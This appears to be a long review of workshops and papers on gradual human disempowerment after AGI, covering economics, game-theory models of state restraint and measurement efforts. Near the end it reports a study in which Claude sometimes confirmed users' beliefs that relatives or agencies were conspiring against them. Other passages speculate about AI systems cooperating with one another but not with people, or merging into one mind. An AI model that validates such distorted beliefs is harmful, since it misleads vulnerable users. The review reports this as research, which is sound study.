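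An audience member pointed out that when strategy-stealing fails, it is often hard to tell whether good or bad agents would lose more. Carlsmith replied that he had been free to choose which rival values to set against good ones, and admitted that this was a bit of a cheat. This gave him some hope, because real competition might never produce the particular rival he feared. Someone else thought his conclusion sounded much like how liberal democracies have handled capitalism, by allowing competition but restricting some of its forms. Carlsmith agreed that the answer was probably the right mixture of freedom and control, and said that "sometimes the true take is kind of boring". He had described the problem more precisely than the paper did, but had not found an arrangement that would solve it.

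#### Ngo on living with more powerful beings

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power. If he is right, people cannot rely on being their equals. He suggested aiming for healthy relationships between unequals, like the one between a parent and a child.

This comparison matters because parents look after babies who do no useful work. If institutions and everyone else served only the people they needed, no baby would survive. So the strong can care for the weak without needing them, and can do so reliably over many generations.

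However, natural selection favoured parents' love because children carry their parents' genes, and nothing similar would make AI systems care about people. Children also grow up, whereas people might remain weaker than AI systems for ever. When parents are cruel, relatives or courts can sometimes step in. A frail old man whose daughter manages his money may be a closer comparison, since he will not become independent again. Her love protects him, but he is safer if a bank or a brother also checks the accounts.

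Somebody in the audience asked how to create the necessary love and care. According to Schaeffer's notes, Ngo replied that an earlier version of his idea had been an aristocracy, in which only the wishes of the more capable beings counted. He was now trying to combine it with the modern belief in equality, and said there was a lot of work to do. That seems right, because the relationship he described would be worth having but would also have to survive Carlsmith's problem, which is that beings that spend resources on people could lose ground to beings that don't. If the economy were large enough, though, the share of resources spent on people would be tiny.

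#### Steinhardt on moral tales for machines

Jacob Steinhardt runs Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave. He talked about how future AI systems will influence their own development. Language models learn from text on the internet, and more and more of that text is by or about AI. What people and machines write about AI today therefore affects how later models behave.

The Sydney transcripts had this effect by accident. Steinhardt proposed doing the same deliberately, by filling the internet with high-quality examples of AI systems acting on good values. Duvenaud (2025), in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, compared this to reading moral fables to children.

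The proposal has practical advantages that most ideas in this field lack. A few people could start immediately without a treaty, and their examples could influence every company that trains on public text. But the effect might be small, because companies filter their data and then train their models further for particular purposes. A military contractor, for example, could easily train away what a model had learned from stories. Someone would also have to decide which values the examples should show, and people with worse values could publish stories too.

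Even if Steinhardt's idea worked completely, it would not solve the problem of competition. Well-behaved models might lose business to ruthless ones, or serve a government that no longer needed its citizens. The idea would make good behaviour more likely at the start, which would matter most if early AI systems shape later ones.

#### Ovadya on AI delegates

Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation argued that democratic institutions need new abilities to withstand pressure from AI. He discussed AI delegates and new ways for large numbers of people to coordinate, both of which resemble the paper's proposals for strengthening human influence.

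Delegates might, for example, help a city decide where to build a power station. At present, a few dozen residents attend a public meeting, and most of them are retired or angry about the plan. With delegates, each of the city's 500,000 residents could have an AI system that knew what they cared about, read the whole proposal and argued for them. The delegates might find a compromise in an afternoon, such as a different site with lower bills for the nearest streets, and the residents could then vote on it. People would have much more influence than they do now, without becoming full-time activists.

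Delegates would have to be loyal to the residents, though, and a delegate from the company that wants to build the power station might not be. Residents might also stop reading what their delegates had agreed to, which would make the vote a formality. Most importantly, delegates can express what people want but cannot make a government listen. An automated state that did not need its citizens could ignore 500,000 of their opinions, however well argued. Such institutions therefore seem most useful if people build them early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

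Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that researchers should align AI together with the institutions that develop and use it, and warned that written instructions and rankings of preferences are poor ways to specify values. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, proposed studying corporations, since societies have long tried to make them serve the public. The audience suggested looking at how companies come to act against their own shareholders. That would be a useful test of Davidson's and Roger's arguments, which both rely on shareholders staying in control.

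#### Duvenaud's verdict

Duvenaud wrote afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected after AGI. He did not think people were obviously doomed, but the best plan still seemed to him to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

This is an unkind but recognisable summary of Greenblatt's position that honest AI advisers and secure ownership would protect people. Greenblatt thinks both are fairly likely if aligning AI takes few resources, so he regards what Duvenaud calls hope as a reasonable expectation. The workshop did not settle this disagreement, but specialists who had thought about the problem for some time seem to have had little to offer beyond the plan Greenblatt had already defended.

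Duvenaud wished he had asked the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He thinks experts speculate too little, perhaps because speculating looks amateurish. He also thinks more speculation would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the field is. He found historical comparisons useful because they get people to think about the future as something that will really happen.

Duvenaud also worried that the event might mislead people. He had hoped it would make more of them realise that there was basically no plan, but feared it would look as though experts were "calmly handling the situation". The Schwartz Reisman Institute quoted this warning near the top of its account, then said the workshop had "underscored the value of convening diverse perspectives". A hurried reader of that account could easily get the very impression Duvenaud feared. He did not think a conference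 about whether to panic would be productive either, and he asked readers for suggestions.

### The second meeting, in San Diego

The second workshop took place on 3 December 2025 in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS conference. It was free but by invitation only. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI would transform society and that people could control or align it. This kept the discussion on what could still go wrong afterwards. Duvenaud and Kulveit organised the workshop with help from Maria Kostylew and Stephen Casper, who had spoken in Vancouver about the spread of powerful open models.

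#### Korinek on who is scarce

Anton Korinek, whose model of wages appears in the paper, gave a talk that the organisers published as *The economics of transformative AI*. He placed the argument about people being needed in a longer history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main limit on production. Populations grew until an extra worker produced only about enough to feed himself, so workers were easy to replace, most people stayed poor, and those who controlled land had the power. Then machines multiplied faster than people, labour became scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose to about 20 times their earlier level. AI could reverse this, because anyone who wanted more labour could build another server farm or robot.

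This improves on the paper's version of the argument. Medieval lords needed peasants because land produces little by itself, yet most peasants lived badly. Their lives improved after the Black Death killed so many that landowners had to compete for workers. People seem to gain more from being scarce than from being needed as a group, which would also help explain why planters treated the slaves they depended on so cruelly while they could buy more. If so, people could lose their bargaining power long before AI can replace every worker. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse when machines can do most tasks but not all.

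Korinek also warned against the idea of a "post-scarcity" economy. Economists call something scarce if it has a price, and he expects many things to have prices even in a very rich world. People's living standards depend on how their incomes compare with those prices. Suppose a family with a basic income of $30,000 spends $20,000 on things that machines can make and $10,000 on rent. If those things become ten times cheaper but competition for land makes rent five times higher, the family needs $52,000 to live as before and can no longer afford its home.

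He was more cautious about timing. He estimated that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely mental work, so AI without capable robots might not cause dramatic growth. He added that automating mental work successfully would make it enormously profitable to automate the rest.

#### Millidge on competition that produces kindness

Beren Millidge, who had argued that owning capital would not protect people, gave one of the more hopeful talks, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Many people fear that competition among AI systems will eliminate everything except the drive to multiply. Millidge replied that human values themselves came out of fierce competition, so something must be wrong with a theory in which competition destroys them. The talk is also an indirect answer to Carlsmith.

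Millidge's evidence comes from biology. Plankton have competed for sunlight for a very long time in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, and no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in beating it, which protects variety, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection. In animals that live in groups, competition also rewards cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. Millidge thinks affection helps maintain such groups and anger helps them punish cheats. He sees similar drives in many mammals, and suspects that societies of AI systems would develop something comparable.

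He set out conditions for this, including that the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, and meet repeatedly and remember how the others behaved. A little game theory shows why these matter. Two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. One who cheats gains 5, but the other then refuses to trade again, and each gains only 1 a year by working alone. If δ is the probability that they will be able to deal again the following year, honesty pays when

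δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

AI systems might last for centuries and never forget who cheated them, so δ could be close to 1 and cooperation among them could be even stronger than among people. But the calculation holds only if the victim can punish the cheat. If one trader is so powerful that it can take 5 every year whatever the other does, it never does better by being honest, however long the relationship lasts.

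After AGI, people might be in the weaker trader's position. Millidge's argument gives good reason to think that AI systems could be kind, fair and even affectionate to one another, but much less reason to think they would treat people that way. Humans, for example, cooperate with one another in enormous numbers and still keep chickens in cages. Carlsmith's remark about how people treat the weak also applies here.

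Equality among the AI systems may not last either. Millidge argued that empires have stayed limited in size partly because a ruler has to trust generals and officials who may betray him. An AI could instead send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them, which would remove an important limit on size. He thought it very possible that everything would eventually merge into one mind. A mind that others joined willingly might have to offer values they could all accept, as liberal societies do, but people would have little power to bargain over the terms.

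Millidge said he had no good answers about what to do, but he made two preliminary suggestions. The first was to align as many AI systems as possible to different but overlapping values, so that they would band together against any dangerous one. This is sensible if AI systems stay numerous. The second was to connect human brains directly to computers so that people could take part. This would help people meet his condition of equal power, but it depends on technology that is far behind AI.

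#### Douglas's reflections and the replies

Raymond Douglas posted his reflections online the following week, and was a little more encouraged than Duvenaud had been in the summer. He wrote that nobody had good answers about how the world could be pleasant for people after AGI, but that participants were at least beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question. He thought whether an outcome was truly stable would depend on economics, technology, how human ideologies develop, and the physics of civilisations spread across planets.

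After a talk by Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which plans for the economic disruption AI may cause, he wrote that a proper basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive. A reader disagreed, arguing that even 1% of AI companies would be enough to give everyone on Earth a much better life once AI had made the world rich and most work very cheap.

Both could be right about different dates. Paying 8.2 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $82 trillion, roughly 70% of current world output. For 1% of AI companies' profits to cover it, those profits would have to be about 70 times current world output. An economy growing by 18% a year, as in one of Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios, would take about 26 years to become that large. So the reader's figure is possible after explosive growth, but people who lose their wages before then would need something else to live on.

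Douglas explained that he had meant something similar. Reaching a worldwide basic income would take huge taxes, huge growth or both, and he expected some dangerous instability on the way. A reliable system would be difficult to set up in advance, and perhaps harder later, when the people who needed it no longer had much leverage. The loss of leverage is a stronger point than the cost, since the cost may fall as people lose the ability to demand the money.

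Another participant had seen less progress than Douglas, and said there had been fairly little specific discussion of the economics and politics of life after AGI. The event's title, however, began with "Post-AGI Economics". He thought the lack of discussion was mainly because it is nobody's job to think about these questions, which fits what Duvenaud told Wiblin about neglect.

Douglas noticed that people seemed to become less pessimistic when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more pessimistic when they thought about it themselves. A reader who had not been there was surprised that other people's effort reassured them, because effort is weak evidence of success. Signs that the problem was easy would be better grounds for optimism. This reasoning seems correct, and it makes Duvenaud's worry more pressing. If seeing experts work hard can reassure other experts, it can presumably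 reassure the public too.

The participants came for different reasons. Some thought alignment was fairly easy and wanted to solve the problems that would come next. Others thought it was hard, and hoped that discussing life after AGI would persuade people to stop building it. One reader rejected the whole subject, arguing that an aligned superintelligence would take care of everything and that balances of power looked very hard to keep stable. A single benevolent ruler might be stable, since it would have no rivals, but people would have to get its values right the first time because they would have no way to remove it.

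### The third meeting, in Berkeley

The third workshop was at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley, on 23 and 24 May 2026. It was the first to last two days, and it was not attached to a machine learning conference. The organisers do not appear to have published a summary of it, or attendance figures for any of the three meetings. Their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, shows how the questions had developed. The organisers asked, under political economy, whether any equilibria preserve "non-competitive human values", which is close to Carlsmith's question. They also asked what it would mean for AI systems to participate independently in the economy, and where those systems' beliefs would come from.

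The announced speakers included several people from the earlier debate. Paul Christiano's talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future", which sounds like the sort of concrete proposal that Duvenaud had found missing in Vancouver. Andrew Critch planned to speak on "Schelling Goodness", presumably named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing the option that stands out. Seb Krier's subject was "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining takes little enough time and money. AI delegates might reduce both, though a person with nothing to offer would still get little from a deal.

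Other groups have started to hold events on similar subjects. P-AGI held its *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026 to discuss what research would still be relevant after AGI. Foresight Institute planned *After AGI*, alongside ICML 2026 in Seoul, to map positive futures and spread the benefits of AI more widely.

The Berkeley programme also included David Krueger on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". The San Diego meeting was premised on the assumptions that AGI would arrive and could be controlled. A pause would challenge the first assumption and give people more time to find an arrangement that is both good and stable, if they could keep competitors from breaking the pause.

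## Whether competition would keep people and states from changing course

A pause, like most of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, would work only if rivals kept to it. Both sides of the debate expect competition to push firms and governments to automate, but they disagree about how strong the push would be and whether people who saw where it was leading could stop.

### How rivalry shapes states from the inside

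Toronto's work on this question began before the gradual disempowerment paper came out in January 2025. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the university, and co-authors including Allan Dafoe published *Anarchy as Architect* in the December 2024 issue of International Studies Quarterly. In the study of international relations, "anarchy" means that states have no government above them to protect them from one another. MacInnes and his co-authors claim that rivalry under anarchy selects the internal form of states, and that the forms it favours depend on technology.

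MacInnes applied the idea to people's welfare at the Vancouver workshop, in joint work with Dafoe, who founded the research organisation GovAI. In Schaeffer's notes, the argument of the talk runs roughly as follows:

1. A society's institutions affect how well its people live.
2. The same institutions affect how well the society competes.
3. Competition therefore selects among institutions over time.

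If competition is strong enough, a technology that seems harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The three premises are hard to deny, and the conclusion is only that this can happen, which leaves open the interesting question of how often it does.

The spread of farming is a good example. Skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. But an acre of grain feeds far more people than an acre of forest, so farming societies came to outnumber their neighbours and took much of their land. Farming could therefore spread even if most people would have preferred hunting and gathering.

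Competition can also improve people's lives. After Napoleon's army crushed Prussia's in 1806, the Prussian king issued an edict to end serfdom, partly because his ministers thought free men would farm and fight better than serfs. Warfare then required many willing soldiers, so a state could become stronger by treating ordinary people better.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why a government might lose its reason to look after people. MacInnes adds that a government that still wanted to do so might be unable to afford it. Suppose a state spends 20% of its income on its citizens' health and schooling, which makes its economy 30% larger. It has 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 left to compete with a rival that spends nothing on its citizens and has 1. If AI does all the work and the spending no longer adds anything to the economy, the first state has only 0.8, and its rival has 25% more to spend on weapons and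 research.

This effect depends on the cost of decent treatment. If a very rich economy could support everyone for 1% of its income, the harsh state would have only about 1% more to spend. Geography, allies and luck would usually matter more. Delay might be a greater handicap if the generous state also kept people in charge of decisions that its rival left to machines.

Selection also needs a mechanism: states that compete badly can disappear, or they can copy their rivals. Copying is far more common, and conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. Dafoe described both possibilities to 80,000 Hours. Responding to the old saying that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything but merely opens a door, he said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In his account, one group adopts the technology and gains an advantage, and the others eventually have to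 adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

### Patell's case for two states

Liam Patell answered MacInnes in the next talk. According to GovAI's *Liam Patell*, he studied philosophy at Oxford and now works on American AI policy, particularly national security and international competition. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, he argued that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions. The institute mentions one condition, that only two states are competing.

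Patell used evolutionary game theory, which began in biology. It applies when the success of a behavior depends on how many others adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the "evolution" can be cultural. The theory can therefore apply to states if successful institutions spread and unsuccessful ones die out.

Patell's talk lasted six minutes, and GovAI lists no paper by him that sets out the model. MacInnes argued that competition sometimes makes states treat their citizens worse, and Patell argued that it doesn't always. Both claims can be true, so their disagreement is about which conditions would hold after AGI.

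The Cold War is the obvious example of two dominant rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly for more than 40 years, and most Americans became much richer. Soviet citizens did less well, partly because their government spent so much on its armed forces. But both countries needed workers and soldiers throughout, so the Cold War cannot show whether two states would keep looking after people they no longer needed.

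### A repeated game between two states

A simple game, which is not Patell's model, illustrates why having only two rivals might help. Each year, each of two states either shows restraint, for example by keeping people in charge of its army and continuing to spend money on citizens, or defects by automating everything as fast as possible. The table gives one state's payoff for the year.

| | Other state shows restraint | Other state defects |
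|---|---|---|
| Shows restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both then get 1, although both could have had 3.

If they play every year, each can threaten to defect for ever after the other's first defection. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a state values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good when

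3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5

The same threshold applies to the two traders in the discussion of Millidge's talk. Most governments value next year at least half as much as this one, so restraint seems easy to sustain, but it isn't guaranteed because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. A state that expects its rival to defect every year does best by defecting too, however patient it is.

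Now suppose that one defeat can be final. A state that defects alone has a probability *q* of winning permanently, after which it gets 5 every year. Otherwise, its rival retaliates as before. Restraint now requires

δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − *q*)

If *q* is at least 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because δ is always less than 1. The threat of retaliation does not deter a state that expects to leave nobody able to retaliate.

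Defection can also be hidden. Suppose instead that victory is never permanent, but a defector has only a probability *d* of being found out each year, and it keeps getting 5 until then. In that case, restraint requires

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d*)

| Situation | Smallest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| Defection is always visible and never decisive | 0.50 |
| Lone defector has a 25% chance of permanent victory | 0.67 |
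| Lone defector has a 40% chance of permanent victory | 0.83 |
| Lone defector has a 50% chance or better | None |
| Rival detects defection with a 50% chance each year | 0.67 |
| Rival detects defection with a 10% chance each year | 0.91 |

Software is easier to hide than a missile silo, so low detection rates are plausible. False alarms would also threaten restraint. If there were a 2% chance each year that one state wrongly accused the other and both then defected permanently, restraint would have only an even chance of lasting 34 years. More forgiving strategies would help, but they would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

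The results about decisive victory and hidden defection are consistent with a more detailed model of military technology races by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, in which states have to trade safety against performance. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. Revealing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk if states learn they are far apart, because they then have less reason to cut corners, but it can raise the risk if they learn they are level. An inspection that catches cheats could therefore make a race more dangerous by revealing that it is close.

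Having more rivals doesn't change the threshold if every state can see a defection and they all punish it. But it makes it more likely that at least one leader will be impatient or reckless. If each leader independently has a 90% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them hold back is 81% with two leaders, 35% with ten and 12% with 20. The others might be able to contain a weak defector, so the number of states that could win alone matters more than the total.

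The game also assumes that states care about how well they do, not just about whether they are ahead. Neither state is ahead under mutual restraint, where both get 3, or under mutual defection, where both get 1. A government that cared only about its lead would therefore gain nothing from mutual restraint and would always be tempted to defect. Rivals who fear each other tend to think this way, so Patell's condition of two states might also make restraint harder.

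The history of poison gas supports the idea that fear of retaliation can sustain restraint. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its enemies soon used gas too. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used it in China, in both cases against people who could not retaliate with gas. This history is encouraging for states of roughly equal strength, but much less so for citizens who have lost their bargaining power over their own government.

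### Whether a few leaders could agree

Davidson expects the few people leading the main AI companies and governments to be able to coordinate, and thinks their situation would be very much like the repeated game. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he adds that governments can regulate companies and that AI could help leaders reach agreements if researchers have solved alignment. He sees aligned AI, formal power and human wealth as strong forces counteracting competition.

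He also asks for specific cases in which competition would give powerful people a strong reason to do something that harmed humans, such as pumping out emissions or no longer growing food. When he considered such cases himself, he did not find the pressure convincing. The challenge is reasonable, because the strength of the argument from competition depends on how much people and states would lose in each case by holding back, and most writers on gradual disempowerment have said little about that.

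Regulation works well against rivalry between companies in the same country, because the government can impose the same rule on all of them. No authority can impose a rule on both America and China, so they would have to enforce an agreement themselves. The game suggests they could do so only if each could see the other cheating and neither could win quickly.

Leaders might also agree that a race was wasteful but disagree about how to divide the gains from avoiding it. Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100, and a race would destroy 20 of it, leaving 80 for the winner. If each correctly thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 40 from racing, so both should accept an equal split of the full 100. But if each thinks its chance is 65%, each expects 52. Together they would want at least 104, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both. If honest AI advisers gave both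 governments the same estimate, a deal would become possible again, which supports Davidson's view. The governments would still have to show each other what they had, and any deal might collapse once one of them became much stronger.

Davidson suggests that, in the worst case, leaders could have their brains scanned or wait in a bunker during "ferocious economic/military competition", and later control the resources their AI delegates had won. This might preserve a leader's power if his delegates stayed loyal and didn't lose. It would not help the people outside the bunker, and a leader who expected to be safe would have less reason to end the competition.

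An agreement among leaders might not protect citizens either. Two rulers could promise not to attack each other and still both stop spending money on people they no longer needed. Patell's equilibrium preserves the welfare of citizens, while Davidson's argument is mainly about whether leaders keep control. The same agreement would preserve both citizens' welfare and leaders' control only if citizens had some influence over what their leaders negotiated.

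At the Vancouver workshop, Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope, a project that develops positive visions of the future, described one future that relies heavily on agreement and another that relies on it less. In the first, people coordinate to limit AGI that acts independently and use AI mainly as a tool. In the second, which she called "d/acc", technology develops in a decentralised way. Supporters of d/acc usually emphasise defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity and protection against disease. In the repeated game, good defences would make a defector less likely to win permanently, so states might hold back without trusting each other much.

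### Whether society could respond in time

Davidson's other reason for optimism is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop, and the AI systems or people behind it will resist. Gradual disempowerment would develop more slowly, and once it had begun, people would understand it much better and could have AI help them respond. In the most extreme case, where everyone was losing everything, they would all have a very strong incentive to stop it. Davidson concluded that researchers should mostly leave work on the problem until later.

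This advice is sensible for research that future AI could do better. It is less convincing for institutions such as Ovadya's AI delegates, because people may be able to create them only while they still have bargaining power.

The time people would have to change course depends on how fast AI replaces them. In Korinek and Suh's fastest simulation, a government that took 14 years to act, as the ozone negotiators did, would be about 11 years too late to prevent the collapse in wages. If automation took several decades, such a government would have plenty of time.

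Some governments may also become harder to resist as the harm appears. Fazl Barez of Oxford, who spoke in Vancouver about AI-enabled authoritarianism, identified four politically dangerous features of AI systems: they take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions that nobody can explain, make decisions without a person involved, and work fast enough to bypass democratic oversight. If a system can cancel 100,000 people's benefits overnight, a court that hears appeals one at a time cannot keep up.

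Duvenaud replied to Greenblatt that people might walk into a trap knowingly, and eighteenth-century Poland did something close to this. A single deputy could block the whole parliament, which kept the state weak while its neighbours built large armies. Polish reformers understood the danger and abolished this veto in the constitution of May 1791, but they had waited until their rivals were strong enough to stop them. Russia invaded the following year, partly to undo the reforms, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

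The Polish example shows that a slow decline can end with a short period in which the remedy itself provokes an attack, so a long warning may not give people a long time to act. One example doesn't show that societies usually respond too late. Davidson could point out that the Polish reformers had no superhuman advisers, and that most countries facing a crisis survive it.

### Whether people would resist

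The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that both sides underestimate something simpler, which is that people fight back. Jedlička's critique of August 2026 deals with *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. In condensed form, it argues:

1. Both accounts describe feedback that makes AI's dangers worse, and neither considers feedback that would hold them back.
2. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed how societies used them.
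3. They will probably do the same with AI, and the results will differ between countries with different institutions.

A smooth, largely unopposed slide into disempowerment is less likely than these accounts suggest. Events are more likely to branch into different paths, some of which may involve reversals or violent conflict.

Jedlička supports the second premise with several social mechanisms. How people understand a technology can change its effects, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as with the British law of 1846 that set the standard width of railway track. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, although some may instead become attached to AI companions or carers and defend them. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing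 "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs.

The most novel part of the critique is its distinction between two kinds of singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as runaway self-improvement. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt social change caused by people's expectation of that threshold. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI; ordinary protests or slow regulation would not qualify. It could happen before the technology arrives, so predicting disempowerment might prevent it.

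The critique mostly does not dispute the claim that institutions treat people worse when they no longer need them. It challenges the assumption that AI will replace people in one institution after another with little interruption. It also challenges the claim that the economy, the state and culture will make one another worse, since a public backlash could begin in culture and spread to the other two. It casts doubt on the conclusion that the loss would be global and permanent, because Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently and may follow different paths.

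Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies and accept that one system can help repair another. As he acknowledges, they also briefly consider revolt and expect automated security forces to contain it. But he is right that they say little about who would resist or when resistance might succeed.

The examples of resistance are mixed evidence. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s were more successful, at least in slowing the machines' return. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of resistance were often short-lived, but adds that the workers whom AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise.

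His example of Hollywood's writers supports this. They went on strike in 2023 and won contractual limits on how studios could use AI. But they won because the studios could not yet make their programmes without writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. The strike is good evidence that people will resist while institutions still need them, but weak evidence that they could resist successfully afterwards.

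Jedlička also compares technology to an open door, an image he takes from the historian Alex Roland. People make one choice when they open the door by inventing something, and another when they go through it by using the invention. Dafoe's reply about competition applies to the second choice, because a country that refuses to use an invention may still be unable to ignore the countries that use it.

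Differences between countries make it less likely that every society will lose control in the same way at the same time, and a country that kept its people in charge could be an example to others. But MacInnes's argument also depends on these differences, because competition can select among institutions only if they vary. If Europe protected its workers while its rivals didn't, its policy would survive only if it cost little, if the rivals couldn't exploit the difference, or if Europe could get them to do the same.

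Jedlička does not offer the critique as a complete predictive model, and he allows that some paths could still end in disempowerment. He thinks events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. Failed uprisings can strengthen the governments that suppress them, sometimes for decades. If an uprising failed after the police and army no longer needed human recruits, the government might never have to give way.

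## What has been measured so far

Much of the argument concerns quantities that ordinary statistics do not record, such as how many of a company's decisions people still make. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues listed measures they wanted for the economy, culture and the state. The table compares the main ones with some existing figures.

| Measure they asked for | Existing figures | What those figures leave out |
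|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Labour's share of output | How much of the rest AI produced |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys of firms that use AI | Who makes the decisions |
| Human share of widely consumed content | Estimates of how much new online text AI wrote | How many people read it |
| How common and deep relationships with AI are | Surveys of users and studies of chat records | Whether people would otherwise have had human company |
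| Complexity of legislation | Counts of words and cross-references in laws | Whether people can still understand them |
| AI's role in policy and the security forces | US agencies' public lists of their AI uses | Most military and intelligence uses |

AI's share of GDP is hard to define, let alone measure. Suppose a translation agency earns $1 million a year, pays its translators $300,000, and spends $20,000 on an AI system that drafts 90% of the text. National accounts count the $20,000 as income for the AI company and most of the rest as the agency's profit. AI's share of the agency's output is 2% if measured by what the system costs, but 90% if measured by the words it drafts. Economists would have to choose between measures like these before anyone could say whether AI's share of GDP had passed some dangerous level.

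Company decisions are hard to measure for a different reason, which is that a firm might use AI intensively and still leave every important decision to people. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, carried out between late February and early April 2026, that separates experimental and limited use from intensive use. Of the firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains. The surveyed firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

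Kulveit and colleagues asked how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Counting how often people accept an AI system's recommendations would not be enough. An executive who accepts 95% of them may have checked them all and found them good, or she may have stopped reading them. An auditor could find out by planting a few bad recommendations and seeing how many she caught.

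### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Douglas and Duvenaud, looked for disempowerment in individual people. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the project, did all the experimental analysis and wrote most of the paper. Douglas and Duvenaud supervised the project and helped with the writing and framing. The paper lists Douglas's affiliations as the University of Toronto and Kulveit's research group in Prague.

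Under the paper's definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. One of the paper's examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

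Because a conversation rarely reveals someone's deepest values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make the distortion worse: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

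Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In some of the cases found, Claude confirmed users' belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. The other two kinds each appeared in severe form in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

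The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they immediately regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

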